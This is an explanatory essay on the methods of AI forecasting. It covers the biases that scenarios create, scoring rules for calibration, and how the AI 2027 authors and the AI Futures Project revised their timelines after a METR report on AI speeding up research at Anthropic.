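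The forecasters who read about Poland gave an invasion and a diplomatic break together more than three times the probability that the others gave the break alone, though both events together had to be less likely. Tversky and Kahneman think people naturally ask how likely the break would be if the Soviet Union invaded Poland, and that the fairly high answer raises their estimate of both happening.

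The forecasters have a partial defence. None of them contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version of the question. Some may also have learned from the mention of Poland about a route to a diplomatic break that the other group had overlooked, in which case 0.14% was too low and 0.47% may have been reasonable. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened, but either way the estimates depended heavily on whether the question included a cause. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they think scenarios can be "highly misleading" as the main tool for judging probabilities.

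Imagining an event may be enough to make it seem more likely to a reader, even without a cause to explain it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had recently been champion. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, although their forecasts of the team's record were no different. Carroll also had some students explain the imagined result, which made no further difference.

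Lifland told AXRP that he writes scenarios partly because the subject "feels more pressing or real" in them than in an abstract argument, and because people are more willing to read to the end. If readers had underestimated the chance of fast AI progress because they had never pictured it, a vivid story might bring their estimates closer to the truth. But the story would feel just as real if its claims were false, so that feeling is not evidence that it will happen.

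Imagining several futures, as Shell's planners did, can also lead people to assign them too much probability. Tetlock had political experts work through ways Canada might break up and possible futures for the Japanese economy. Bryan Caplan's *Mind Wide Open*, first published on Econlib (2006), summarises the results. The experts' probabilities for the competing outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should, but to 158% for Canada afterwards. For example, an expert who gives three mutually exclusive outcomes 60%, 50% and 48% has reached 158%, and would have to cut them to about 38%, 32% and 30% to bring the total to 100%.

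The exercise also made the forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for things that didn't happen. The effect was worst among specialists in the topic whom Tetlock called "foxes", open-minded people who draw on many ideas. Foxes normally forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, but here the hedgehogs' habit of dismissing odd possibilities protected them. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, similarly found that the more effort experts put into imagining alternative pasts, the more they risked giving too much probability to too many of them.

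Writing several scenarios corrects for the persuasiveness of a single story only if the writer then adjusts the probabilities so that they add up. Shell's planners didn't have to do this because they gave no probabilities.

The people most exposed to a scenario are the ones who write it. Lifland drafted the first version of what became *AI 2027* in early 2024, and the team published the final version in April 2025. Over that time, his median for AGI moved from 2038 to 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying* post. He mostly credits evidence, such as better scores on AI research tasks and early results from the timelines model, though he thinks one of the shifts came partly from spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. Kokotajlo's median moved later, from 2027 to 2028. Working on the scenario may have influenced both of them, but it clearly didn't outweigh all other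 influences.

### When multiplying gives too low an answer

A sceptic can also misuse the product rule. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination for president. He gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each one, or about a 2% chance of passing all six. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction-market prices implied 74%.

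Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used this case in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* to warn against long chains. He thinks people who build them tend to make three mistakes.

They forget that the probability of each stage has to assume that all the earlier stages happened. Anyone who imagines Trump winning the early contests should also imagine having been wrong about him, and raise their estimate of his chances in the later ones. Yudkowsky thinks this is hard even for people who know the rule, because an imagined surprise changes their minds less than a real one does.

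They leave out other routes to the same result.

People also avoid extreme percentages. To match the markets' 74%, a forecaster would have had to give Trump's last two stages chances of about 90% and 80%, which many careful people would have thought overconfident at the time. If nobody is willing to say 95%, a sceptic can make any outcome look improbable by dividing it into enough stages.

The first mistake can have an enormous effect. Suppose ten steps each have an 80% chance when considered separately, and all of them depend on whether AI can greatly speed up AI research. There is a 75% chance that it can, and then each step has a 98% chance. If it can't, each step has only a 26% chance. Every step still has an overall chance of 80%, because $0.75 \times 0.98 + 0.25 \times 0.26 = 0.80$. But the chance that all ten happen is

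$$0.75 \times 0.98^{10} + 0.25 \times 0.26^{10} \approx 61\%,$$

compared with 11% for someone who multiplied the ten separate figures.

Many of the events in *AI 2027* share a cause. If AI speeds up research as much as the team assumed, automated coding, automated research and superintelligence are all likely to follow in quick succession. A critic who gives each of them a middling probability and multiplies will get too low a number. The Chinese theft, the vote and the AIs' exact goals depend much less on that speedup, so multiplying their probabilities produces less error.

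Other routes to the same outcome matter most when estimating the probability of the final outcome. If one detailed route to a catastrophe has an 11% chance and four separate routes have a 5% chance each, with no overlap, the total chance of catastrophe by these routes is 31%.

Jeff Kaufman objected to the word "fallacy". Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example". Kaufman replied in March 2016, both below Yudkowsky's post and in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He said that his percentage for each stage already assumed that the earlier stages had happened, and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He wanted to see more examples of the method, and whether it had been useful, before anyone called it a fallacy.

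He has a point, because the product rule is true and any mistake must be in the numbers people put into it. But people may not be able to get those numbers right. Kaufman made about 30 estimates, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that Kaufman gave the freezing and storage only about a 3% chance of going well. If they did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, and then nearly all his later estimates would need to change.

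Adding up the probabilities of many separate routes to an outcome tends to give a total that is too high. Tetlock's experts listed possibilities, found each one believable, and gave them probabilities that summed to far more than 100%. Multiplying through a long chain of steps tends to give a number that is too low, so a forecaster who wants the probability of a whole family of scenarios should estimate it both ways and find out why the answers differ.

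### What readers made of "2027"

Kokotajlo and his co-authors mostly haven't defended their story by saying that it was only a scenario, as people sometimes do when a story looks wrong. In their introduction, they call it both their "best guess" and "one of many possible futures". They also print a recommendation from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who describes it as a "scenario-type prediction". Lifland calls it a "predictive scenario".

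When the team began writing *AI 2027*, 2027 was lead author Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of AGI. By February 2025, two months before publication, his median had moved to 2028, but Lifland says that shifting the whole story by a year would have taken a lot of work, so they left it alone. When the scenario was published, Kokotajlo therefore thought that AGI would probably arrive after 2027. A footnote to the second sentence of the introduction explains that the team's medians were somewhat later than the story, which showed roughly their mode.

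Many readers took the title more literally. Lifland told AXRP that the name helped draw more attention to the date than the team had anticipated. Some people fixed on 2027 exactly, and some were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median. He still thinks the attention was good overall, because many people came to believe that AGI could arrive soon, which was the team's message.

On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a paragraph to the introduction "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that "we don't know exactly when AGI will be built" and repeated the point about modes and medians, this time in the main text.

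When the AI Futures Project published its new model at the end of December 2025, the Daily Mirror's headline was "AI expert reveals exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity". In a January 2026 post, the project listed three errors in such coverage. Some articles implied that the team had been confident of 2027. Several compared the mode of the old forecast with a median from the new one. Several also attributed to Kokotajlo a forecast that used Lifland's settings, which the website showed by default and labelled as Lifland's. The project has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default. It also accepted some of the blame for the second error, because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode "very prominently".

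The team and its critics disagree about who made the date the focus. The team regards the story as the main work. It says it spent about 5% as much effort on the timelines model as on the story, and it wishes more of the good criticism had been about the story. Lifland says the date forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning. The writers forecast computing power first and then copied the results into the text, but they didn't do this with the dates. Many readers assumed that a model had generated the whole story.

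Critics answer that the scenario made news because of its early date. People who worry about AI had discussed a very fast rise to superintelligence for years, and some had imagined a much faster one, but few had put a year on it in a title. The critics are right. Readers notice a title more than a footnote, and the team could have renamed the scenario when Kokotajlo's median moved, without rewriting the story. But the authors never said "exactly how long is left", and the headline writers are to blame for that claim.

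A title isn't the only cause of such misreadings, because people have misread METR's graph in similar ways even though it has no forecast date on it. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), technological optimists use the graph to argue that AGI is close, people worried about safety use it as evidence of coming catastrophe, and chief executives have changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. The graph doesn't measure how close AGI is, how likely a catastrophe is, or whether AI could replace a department.

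METR publishes plenty of warnings. In its January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, it calls speculation about the effects of months-long or years-long horizons "fraught". It also says it can't measure horizons at 99% reliability, which would matter a lot to an executive who wanted to remove people from a process. That would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, and almost none could be faulty. If 2% were impossible to pass, no AI could reach 99%, and every model's horizon would come out as zero. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note, told MIT Technology Review in February 2026 that publicity strips out caveats like these.

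If he is right, forecasters should expect most people to see only the title and the graph, and should choose both with those people in mind. The *AI 2027* team could reasonably have been surprised by how many people read the scenario, since Lifland says the attention was at about the 90th percentile of what he expected, but their surprise that readers noticed the year is harder to understand.

### Telling a prediction from an exploration

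Four questions help to show whether a scenario contains a prediction, whatever its author calls it.

| Question | What suggests a prediction | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Does the author describe one path or several? | A single path | One path until late 2027, then two endings |
| Are the dates exact? | Particular events in particular months or years | Month by month during 2027 |
| Does the author give a probability for the path, and another for its family? | A high figure for either; with no figure, readers will guess | Neither in the introduction; separate forecasts give odds for some dates |
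| Does the author claim credit for hits? | Yes | Yes |

Lifland says the team wrote a second ending for *AI 2027* partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. But both endings share the same dates up to the autumn of 2027, so the second conveys uncertainty about whether people survive, not about when superhuman AI arrives.

Unclear probabilities are the easiest problem for an author to fix. The first page could include a sentence such as this one, with invented numbers: "we give this exact path well under 1%, AGI by the end of 2027 about 30%, and a takeover by misaligned AI at any date about 40%." Readers would then know what the author was predicting. It would also stop a critic from treating a wrong detail as a refutation, and stop the author from falling back on the details when the general claim fails.

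Credit is the most revealing of the four. In their introduction, Kokotajlo and colleagues call the 2021 story "surprisingly successful" and present it as a reason to take the new one seriously. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project published grades for the predictions that *AI 2027* made about 2025, and Lifland and colleagues re-evaluated its predictions later that year. Such grading is good practice, and few scenario writers do it. But anyone who takes credit for what a scenario gets right has made a prediction and has to accept what it gets wrong too, so if AGI in December 2027 would count in the scenario's favour, AGI in 2035 has to count against it.

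Shell's work on oil shows how exploring possible futures can turn into predicting one. Its planners dropped the three comfortable scenarios and told managers that a sharp price rise was certain. From then on, they were predicting the rise and exploring only its timing and consequences.

One scenario can also contain both kinds of statement. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland for AXRP, suggested that the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* is a forecast of what governments would do but wishful thinking about how easily researchers could make AI safe. He expected the group's next scenario, which became Plan A, to be wishful about governments and realistic about the difficulty of making AI safe, and Lifland agreed with this description. The four questions therefore apply to Plan A's account of the technology but not to its account of what governments do.

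## How to test calibration before the dates arrive

If a scenario or a date is meant as a prediction, readers need to know how good its author is at predicting. Waiting for AGI won't help much, because its arrival is only one event. Before then, observers can score forecasts with earlier deadlines, partly score a forecast of a date that hasn't come, and check whether forecasters revise their views as the evidence warrants.

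### Scoring one probability

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, she expects a Brier score (where lower is better) of

$$0.7 \times (1-0.7)^2 + 0.3 \times (0-0.7)^2 = 0.21.$$

If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, she expects a Brier penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.25 for exaggerating to 90%. No answer gives her a lower expected penalty than the honest one, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. Some natural-looking formulas reward exaggeration instead. If the penalty were the plain difference between forecast and outcome rather than its square, she would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

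The logarithmic score is also proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 70% scores $-\ln 0.7 = 0.36$ if the event happens and $-\ln 0.3 = 1.20$ if it doesn't.

The two rules differ most on events that a forecaster thought nearly impossible. Suppose one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. A forecast of 0% would get an infinitely bad logarithmic score.

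### Scoring a date that hasn't come

A forecast of a date spreads probability over many years, and each year that passes without the event tests part of the forecast. The logarithmic scoring rule uses the probability the forecaster gave to the year the event happened or, if it hasn't happened yet, the probability they gave to it happening after today.

The invented forecast from the start of 2025 gives a 12% chance of AGI by the end of 2026, 18% in 2027 and 49% after 2029. A slower forecast gives 1%, 2% and 90% for the same periods.

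| What happens | Faster forecast | Slower forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI by the end of 2026 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| No AGI by the end of 2029 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| AGI arrives in 2027 | 1.71 | 3.91 |

The slower forecaster stays ahead until AGI arrives, and until then someone who said "never" would have a perfect score. A sceptic's lead before any arrival is therefore weak evidence. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, an observer should raise the odds on the slower forecaster by only about an eighth, whereas an arrival in 2027 should raise the odds on the faster one ninefold.

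A Brier version treats whether the event has happened by the end of each year as a separate yes-or-no question and adds up the scores. Unlike the logarithmic rule, it gives some credit for being off by a year.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts will take a while to separate in this way. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published these dates for an Automated Coder.

| Chance of arrival by the date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
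|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | January 2027 | June 2027 | January 2027 |
| 50% | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| 90% | April 2030 | October 2070 | January 2050 |

If January 2027 ends without an Automated Coder, Kokotajlo and Halstead each score about 0.11 and Lifland only slightly less. If April 2030 ends without one, Kokotajlo scores 2.3 and Lifland about 0.7, which would favour Lifland by roughly five to one.

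These forecasts could prove impossible to score for two reasons. They apply only if nobody deliberately slows development, so a pause would void them. The definition of an Automated Coder also depends on what a company would rather give up, a choice companies may never have to make.

### Why fifty claims may be worth two

A long scenario like *AI 2027* contains dozens of claims with early deadlines, but grading them provides less evidence about calibration than their number suggests, because most of them depend on how fast AI progresses overall. If progress is slower than the scenario predicts, the benchmark scores, the revenue and the automation of coding will all tend to come late.

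Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 50 claims and gives each one 70%. There is a 70% chance that progress is fast, in which case each claim has a 90% chance of coming true. If progress is slow, each has only a 23% chance. Overall, each claim has a 70% chance, yet the forecaster will almost never get the expected 35 right. The count will be about 45 if progress is fast, which looks underconfident, or about 12 if it is slow, which looks badly overconfident.

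For $n$ claims with correlation $\rho$ between each pair, the number of independent claims that would be equally informative is

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

In this example the correlation is 0.44, so the 50 claims are worth about 2.2 independent ones. Another 450 claims of the same kind would barely change that. It would help more to add claims that don't depend on the pace of progress, such as whether a government restricts exports, or to add forecasts by the same person for different periods. Asking more people about the same two years helps less, since one unexpected change of pace would make them all wrong.

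If a scenario gives no probabilities, observers can grade its accuracy by checking what happened and how far each number was out, but they can't grade its calibration. *AI 2027* forecast that agents would score 65% on a test of computer use, but gave no probability for that forecast. If the real score was lower, readers can't know whether the team had been 55% or 95% sure. If the scenario had given each number a range with an 80% chance of containing the true value, readers could have counted how many of the ranges did.

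Scott Alexander came closest to giving a probability for the scenario's speed when he suggested in Astral Codex Ten that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". This is a single clear claim that events had about a 20% chance of moving at least as fast.

### What changes of mind reveal

Forecasters' revisions are also evidence of their calibration. If someone who says 40% today already expects to say 50% next month, they should say 50% now. So a rational forecaster's future probability should, on average, equal their present one. The next revision can be more likely to go down than up, but then a move up must be larger to balance it.

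The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measured movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as $p(1-p)$, which is greatest at 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. Let $p_0$ be today's probability and $p_1$ tomorrow's, which is still unknown. Because the average of $p_1$ is $p_0$,

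$$E[(p_1-p_0)^2] = E[p_1^2]-p_0^2 = p_0(1-p_0)-E[p_1(1-p_1)].$$

The left side is the expected movement and the right side is the expected fall in uncertainty, so the two should match over many revisions and questions. Forecasters whose estimates move a lot without becoming more certain are probably overreacting to news, while those who become very certain with little movement may have ignored it.

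An invented series of probabilities for one event runs 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.7. The changes are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4, so movement, the sum of their squares, is $0.09+0.04+0.16=0.29$. Uncertainty starts at $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ and ends at $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, so it rose by 0.05 when it should have fallen by 0.29.

That looks bad, but a single series proves little because the rule holds only on average. When a rational forecaster says 20% and then learns the answer, the probability drops to zero four times in five, a movement of 0.04, and jumps to 100% one time in five, a movement of 0.64. The average movement is 0.16, which equals the initial uncertainty, though neither outcome comes close to that average. A critic who saw only the jump would conclude that the forecaster had moved four times as much as they should have.

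The test also can't detect some revisions. Starting from 50%, a single change of any size reduces uncertainty by exactly as much as it adds movement, so a forecaster who goes from 50% to 90% on a rumour passes.

The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to a median date. In the invented AGI forecast, the median at the start of 2025 is 2029. If AGI does not arrive in 2025 or 2026, the 12% chance assigned to those years is gone, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 falls from 51% to $39/88$, or 44%. The median has then moved past 2029 without any surprising news. The forecaster could have said in advance that this slip had an 88% chance of happening, because it would happen unless AGI arrived in those two years.

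### How the AI Futures Project's medians moved

AI Futures Project has published its members' past median forecasts, some from years before the group existed. It now calls AGI "Top-Expert-Dominating AI". The table lists that milestone separately from the two narrower ones. The later rows come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* and the August and November 2026 updates.

| Milestone | Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
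|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| AGI | July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | |
| AGI | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | |
| AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | |
| AGI | April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | |
| Automated Coder | January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
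| Superhuman AI Researcher | August 2026 | end of 2028 | | |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

Comparing dates from different rows would produce false revisions. Kokotajlo's December 2030 date is for AGI and his November 2027 date is for an Automated Coder, so the gap between them does not show a change in his forecast during 2026. His median for the Automated Coder moved by about two years.

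The medians got later throughout 2025. Uneventful months can explain a little of this. But if a forecaster had put only a few per cent on arrival in 2025, an uneventful year would move the median back by weeks or months, and Kokotajlo's moved by more than two years. He said in November 2025 that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland's reasons were mostly about modelling. He corrected the old model, took account of evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and then moved his forecast again after seeing early results from the new model.

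In 2026 the medians moved earlier again, partly because METR's trend line was faster and Kokotajlo used a lower threshold. The group subtitled its April post "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Updating in both directions is a good sign, although a forecaster who overreacts to each batch of news will also do it.

Lifland's longer record suggests the opposite fault. His median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, then 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and finally 2031 in April 2025. All five revisions moved the date earlier. If each had an even chance of going either way, all five would go the same way one time in 16. Luck is a less likely explanation still, because quiet years should have pushed his date later. He probably responded to the evidence too slowly. In 2021 he was discounting short timelines because he thought people in AI safety were biased towards them, and a year later he said he had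 "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks.

Applying the movement test properly requires each author's probability for a fixed date at each revision. As a rough guess, suppose one author's probability of AGI by the end of 2027 went from 40% in April 2025 to 15% in January 2026 and 50% in November 2026. Movement is then 0.19, and uncertainty has gone from 0.24 to 0.25. At the start, a rational forecaster would have expected a total movement of 0.24 by the time the question was settled. This author would already have made most of that movement without becoming any more certain.

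If the forecast is at 50% when the question is settled, either outcome adds another 0.25, bringing the total to about 0.44. Even with an average of 0.24, totals that large can occur up to 55% of the time, so the round trip is only a reason to be suspicious of the group's revisions. Lifland's and Kokotajlo's series don't count as two separate tests because they share data and a model.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

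The biggest revision followed METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October, held around 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge for the work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

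The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This result applies to tasks with clear instructions and answers.

That confidence interval does not include the uncertainty from METR's choice of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

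METR then guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica notes that METR was confident faster growth in training computation didn't explain the acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The 80% is much harder to check than the 1.9. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the evidence Anthropic redacted includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the full version.

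She worked out what a doubling would require of Anthropic's researchers. Progress comes from more training computation as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Better algorithms depend on computing power for experiments as well as researchers' work. If those two inputs matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or roughly four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones faster, which brings her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speed-up of 12 times.

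Tadepalli used the staff figure in an earlier article that supported METR's findings, but he has since changed his mind (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). The figure came from polls on the office chat service Slack, which people answered with emoji. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher even seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, about what share of the staff they would rather lose than the models, the median answer was 40%. He converts that into a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

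His comparison is a good check on the polls, but it doesn't replace them. OpenAI asked what its researchers would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model, so the answer leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 was already contributing. It also concerns a different company from the polls. METR itself gives the polls little weight. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in May, citing its small sample, its framing and earlier research showing that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

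Tadepalli's stronger objection is about computing power for experiments, as opposed to the final training of a model. METR didn't rule this out as a cause. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling the growth of experimental computing would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Dividing 1.9 by 1.24 leaves about 1.5 for everything else. Tadepalli thinks a company whose researchers had become more productive would be foolish not to give them more chips. That is plausible, though AI would then still be an indirect cause. The distinction matters for a forecast because Anthropic can't keep raising the growth rate of its experimental computing, whereas an effect of AI on research might compound.

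### The November forecast

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published their revision, warning that they had written it quickly and might have made modelling errors. They took METR's figures to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as before. Simple arithmetic gives a similar result, since 80% of a gain of 0.9 is a gain of 0.72. They calculated that this speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

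In August they had published model results that implied a probability for this quantity. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 was less than 4%. This is a calibration test, with a stated probability and an outcome within three months. A 4% event should happen one time in 25, so a single one doesn't show that a model is wrong. Models also make many predictions, and if ten independent quantities each have a 4% chance of coming in that high, at least one will do so about a third of the time. But this quantity is the effect of AI on AI research, which nearly every date in the model depends on, and nobody picked it out of a long list afterwards.

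In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, partly because it expected AI to speed up research less before AI could automate coding. If METR is right, that change made the model worse.

The size of the miss depends on the disputed measurement. With all developers' models included, the ratio is 1.4, and 80% of that gain gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so on that measure he would have been about right.

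Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in how much each ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
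| Extending Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| Extending the speed-ups that staff report | mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from the method that relies most on METR's number. The AI Futures Model includes a feedback loop, so simulations with a high speed-up in November 2026 tend to reach full automation within months. When the group also required simulations to have a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. Davidson's model applies only if AI can keep improving itself through better software, without extra hardware.

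All six authors concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that one would arrive before 2029. Lifland's dates moved further. His median for the Automated Coder, normally an earlier milestone, had been January 2030, so his dates must have moved by at least two years in under three months.

### Resting on one report

METR's report influenced the authors more than any other single source, and they had less other evidence than the number of methods in the table suggests. One method filters simulations by METR's estimate, and others use Anthropic's automation figures or what staff said about their own speed. If something unusual about Anthropic affects all of these, all the dates will be wrong. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the report,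 found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. That finding draws on the same access, so it isn't independent confirmation either.

A forecaster who truly believed the 4% should have been slow to accept the report, because 4% means odds of 24 to 1 against a speed-up of 1.7. The report could bring those odds to even only if METR was 24 times as likely to publish such an estimate when the speed-up was real as when the true figure was lower. METR's estimate is too uncertain for that, since METR said a ratio of 1.3 wouldn't surprise it. The large revision makes more sense if the authors never fully believed the 4%, which came from a model whose results they routinely adjust by judgement.

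Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters were late. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago," he wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time*. This is a serious criticism, because a rational forecaster would raise a probability as soon as public information supported it. But the August forecast came before that documentation, and AI companies have an interest in describing their products as powerful. METR is an outside evaluator with no such interest, so its report is better evidence, particularly as its team, by Mowshowitz's account, hadn't expected much acceleration.

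Tadepalli suspects an error in the other direction and calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". He thinks Google DeepMind's recent return to the front should count against the November forecast. If better internal AI were now the main source of progress, a company that had been behind on internal models should have struggled to catch up. He also points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect AGI to take much longer often accept that AI will automate AI research, but doubt that this would quickly lead to AI mastering other fields, where data are harder to collect. For them, the report is weak evidence about AGI even if all its numbers are correct.

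How much the single source matters can be put in rough figures, all invented. Suppose there is a 75% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if METR's reading is right and a 20% chance if it isn't. Someone who trusts the reading at 70% arrives at

$$0.7 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 0.20 = 0.585,$$

or about 59%. Someone who trusts it at 40% arrives at 42%. The first would call the event likely and the second unlikely, though they agree about everything except the quality of one partly redacted document.

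Neither has to wait until the end of 2027 for evidence. The same measurements at OpenAI and Google DeepMind would show whether the acceleration is limited to Anthropic. Another AECI estimate in the spring would show whether it has continued, and the AI Futures Project could publish its probabilities for that estimate beforehand, as its August model in effect did for November. The February 2027 date is also an early test. If there is no Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of that month, the simulations filtered on METR's estimate will have a logarithmic score of about 0.7, where lower is better, and a forecast centred on mid-2028 will have a score close to zero.

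Lifland and colleagues also called for an industry-wide pause in the same post, followed by an international agreement. If companies and governments take that advice, the forecast's condition will not be met, and nobody will be able to score the forecast.

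## How dated AI forecasts have scored so far

By December 2026, enough deadlines had passed for people to grade the early parts of the best-known forecasts, and many of the graders had made the forecasts themselves. Most of the grades measure accuracy rather than calibration, because the scenarios gave few probabilities.

### The authors' own grade for *AI 2027*

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It gave each quantitative prediction a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario depicted. If something took ten months to reach the level the scenario gave it after five, its multiplier would be 0.5. Overall, the group estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario depicted.

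| Measure | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth in computing power | | mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

The group gave a multiplier of only 17% to "uplift", the speed-up that AI provides to research on AI software. This measure matters most for the rest of the story, because nearly everything that happens in 2027 depends on AI accelerating AI research. The multiplier is low because the group revised its starting point after publication. It decided that AI had been helping less in early 2025 than it had thought, so its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start. Kokotajlo says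 uplift grew at close to the expected rate, rather than a sixth of it, but from a lower level. Nobody can observe uplift directly, so both estimates are the group's own guesses.

The 65% also depends on how the group averaged. Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about computing power, which grew roughly as the scenario said it would. Averaging all 15 gives computing power almost half the weight and produces a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging within categories first, so that computing power counts once, gives between 58% and 66%. The group had a good reason to prefer the categories, even though the result was less flattering. They are more certain about how much computing power there will be than about what it will be able to do.

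The choice matters to anyone who uses the grade to correct the scenario's dates. In the scenario, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by the multiplier adjusts this period for the slower pace.

| Multiplier | Source | Rise begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | lowest average by category | April 2028 | January 2030 |
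| 65% | headline grade | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 75% | mean of the 15 predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | median of the 15 predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The group then moved its own dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly than before. All these figures assume that later events will be delayed in proportion to earlier ones, which might not hold if AI speeds up AI research.

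### Which line the time horizons were on

The grade for time horizons depended on which of the forecasters' two lines was used for comparison, though both have the superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasters' April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the misdrawn graph they had published with the scenario.

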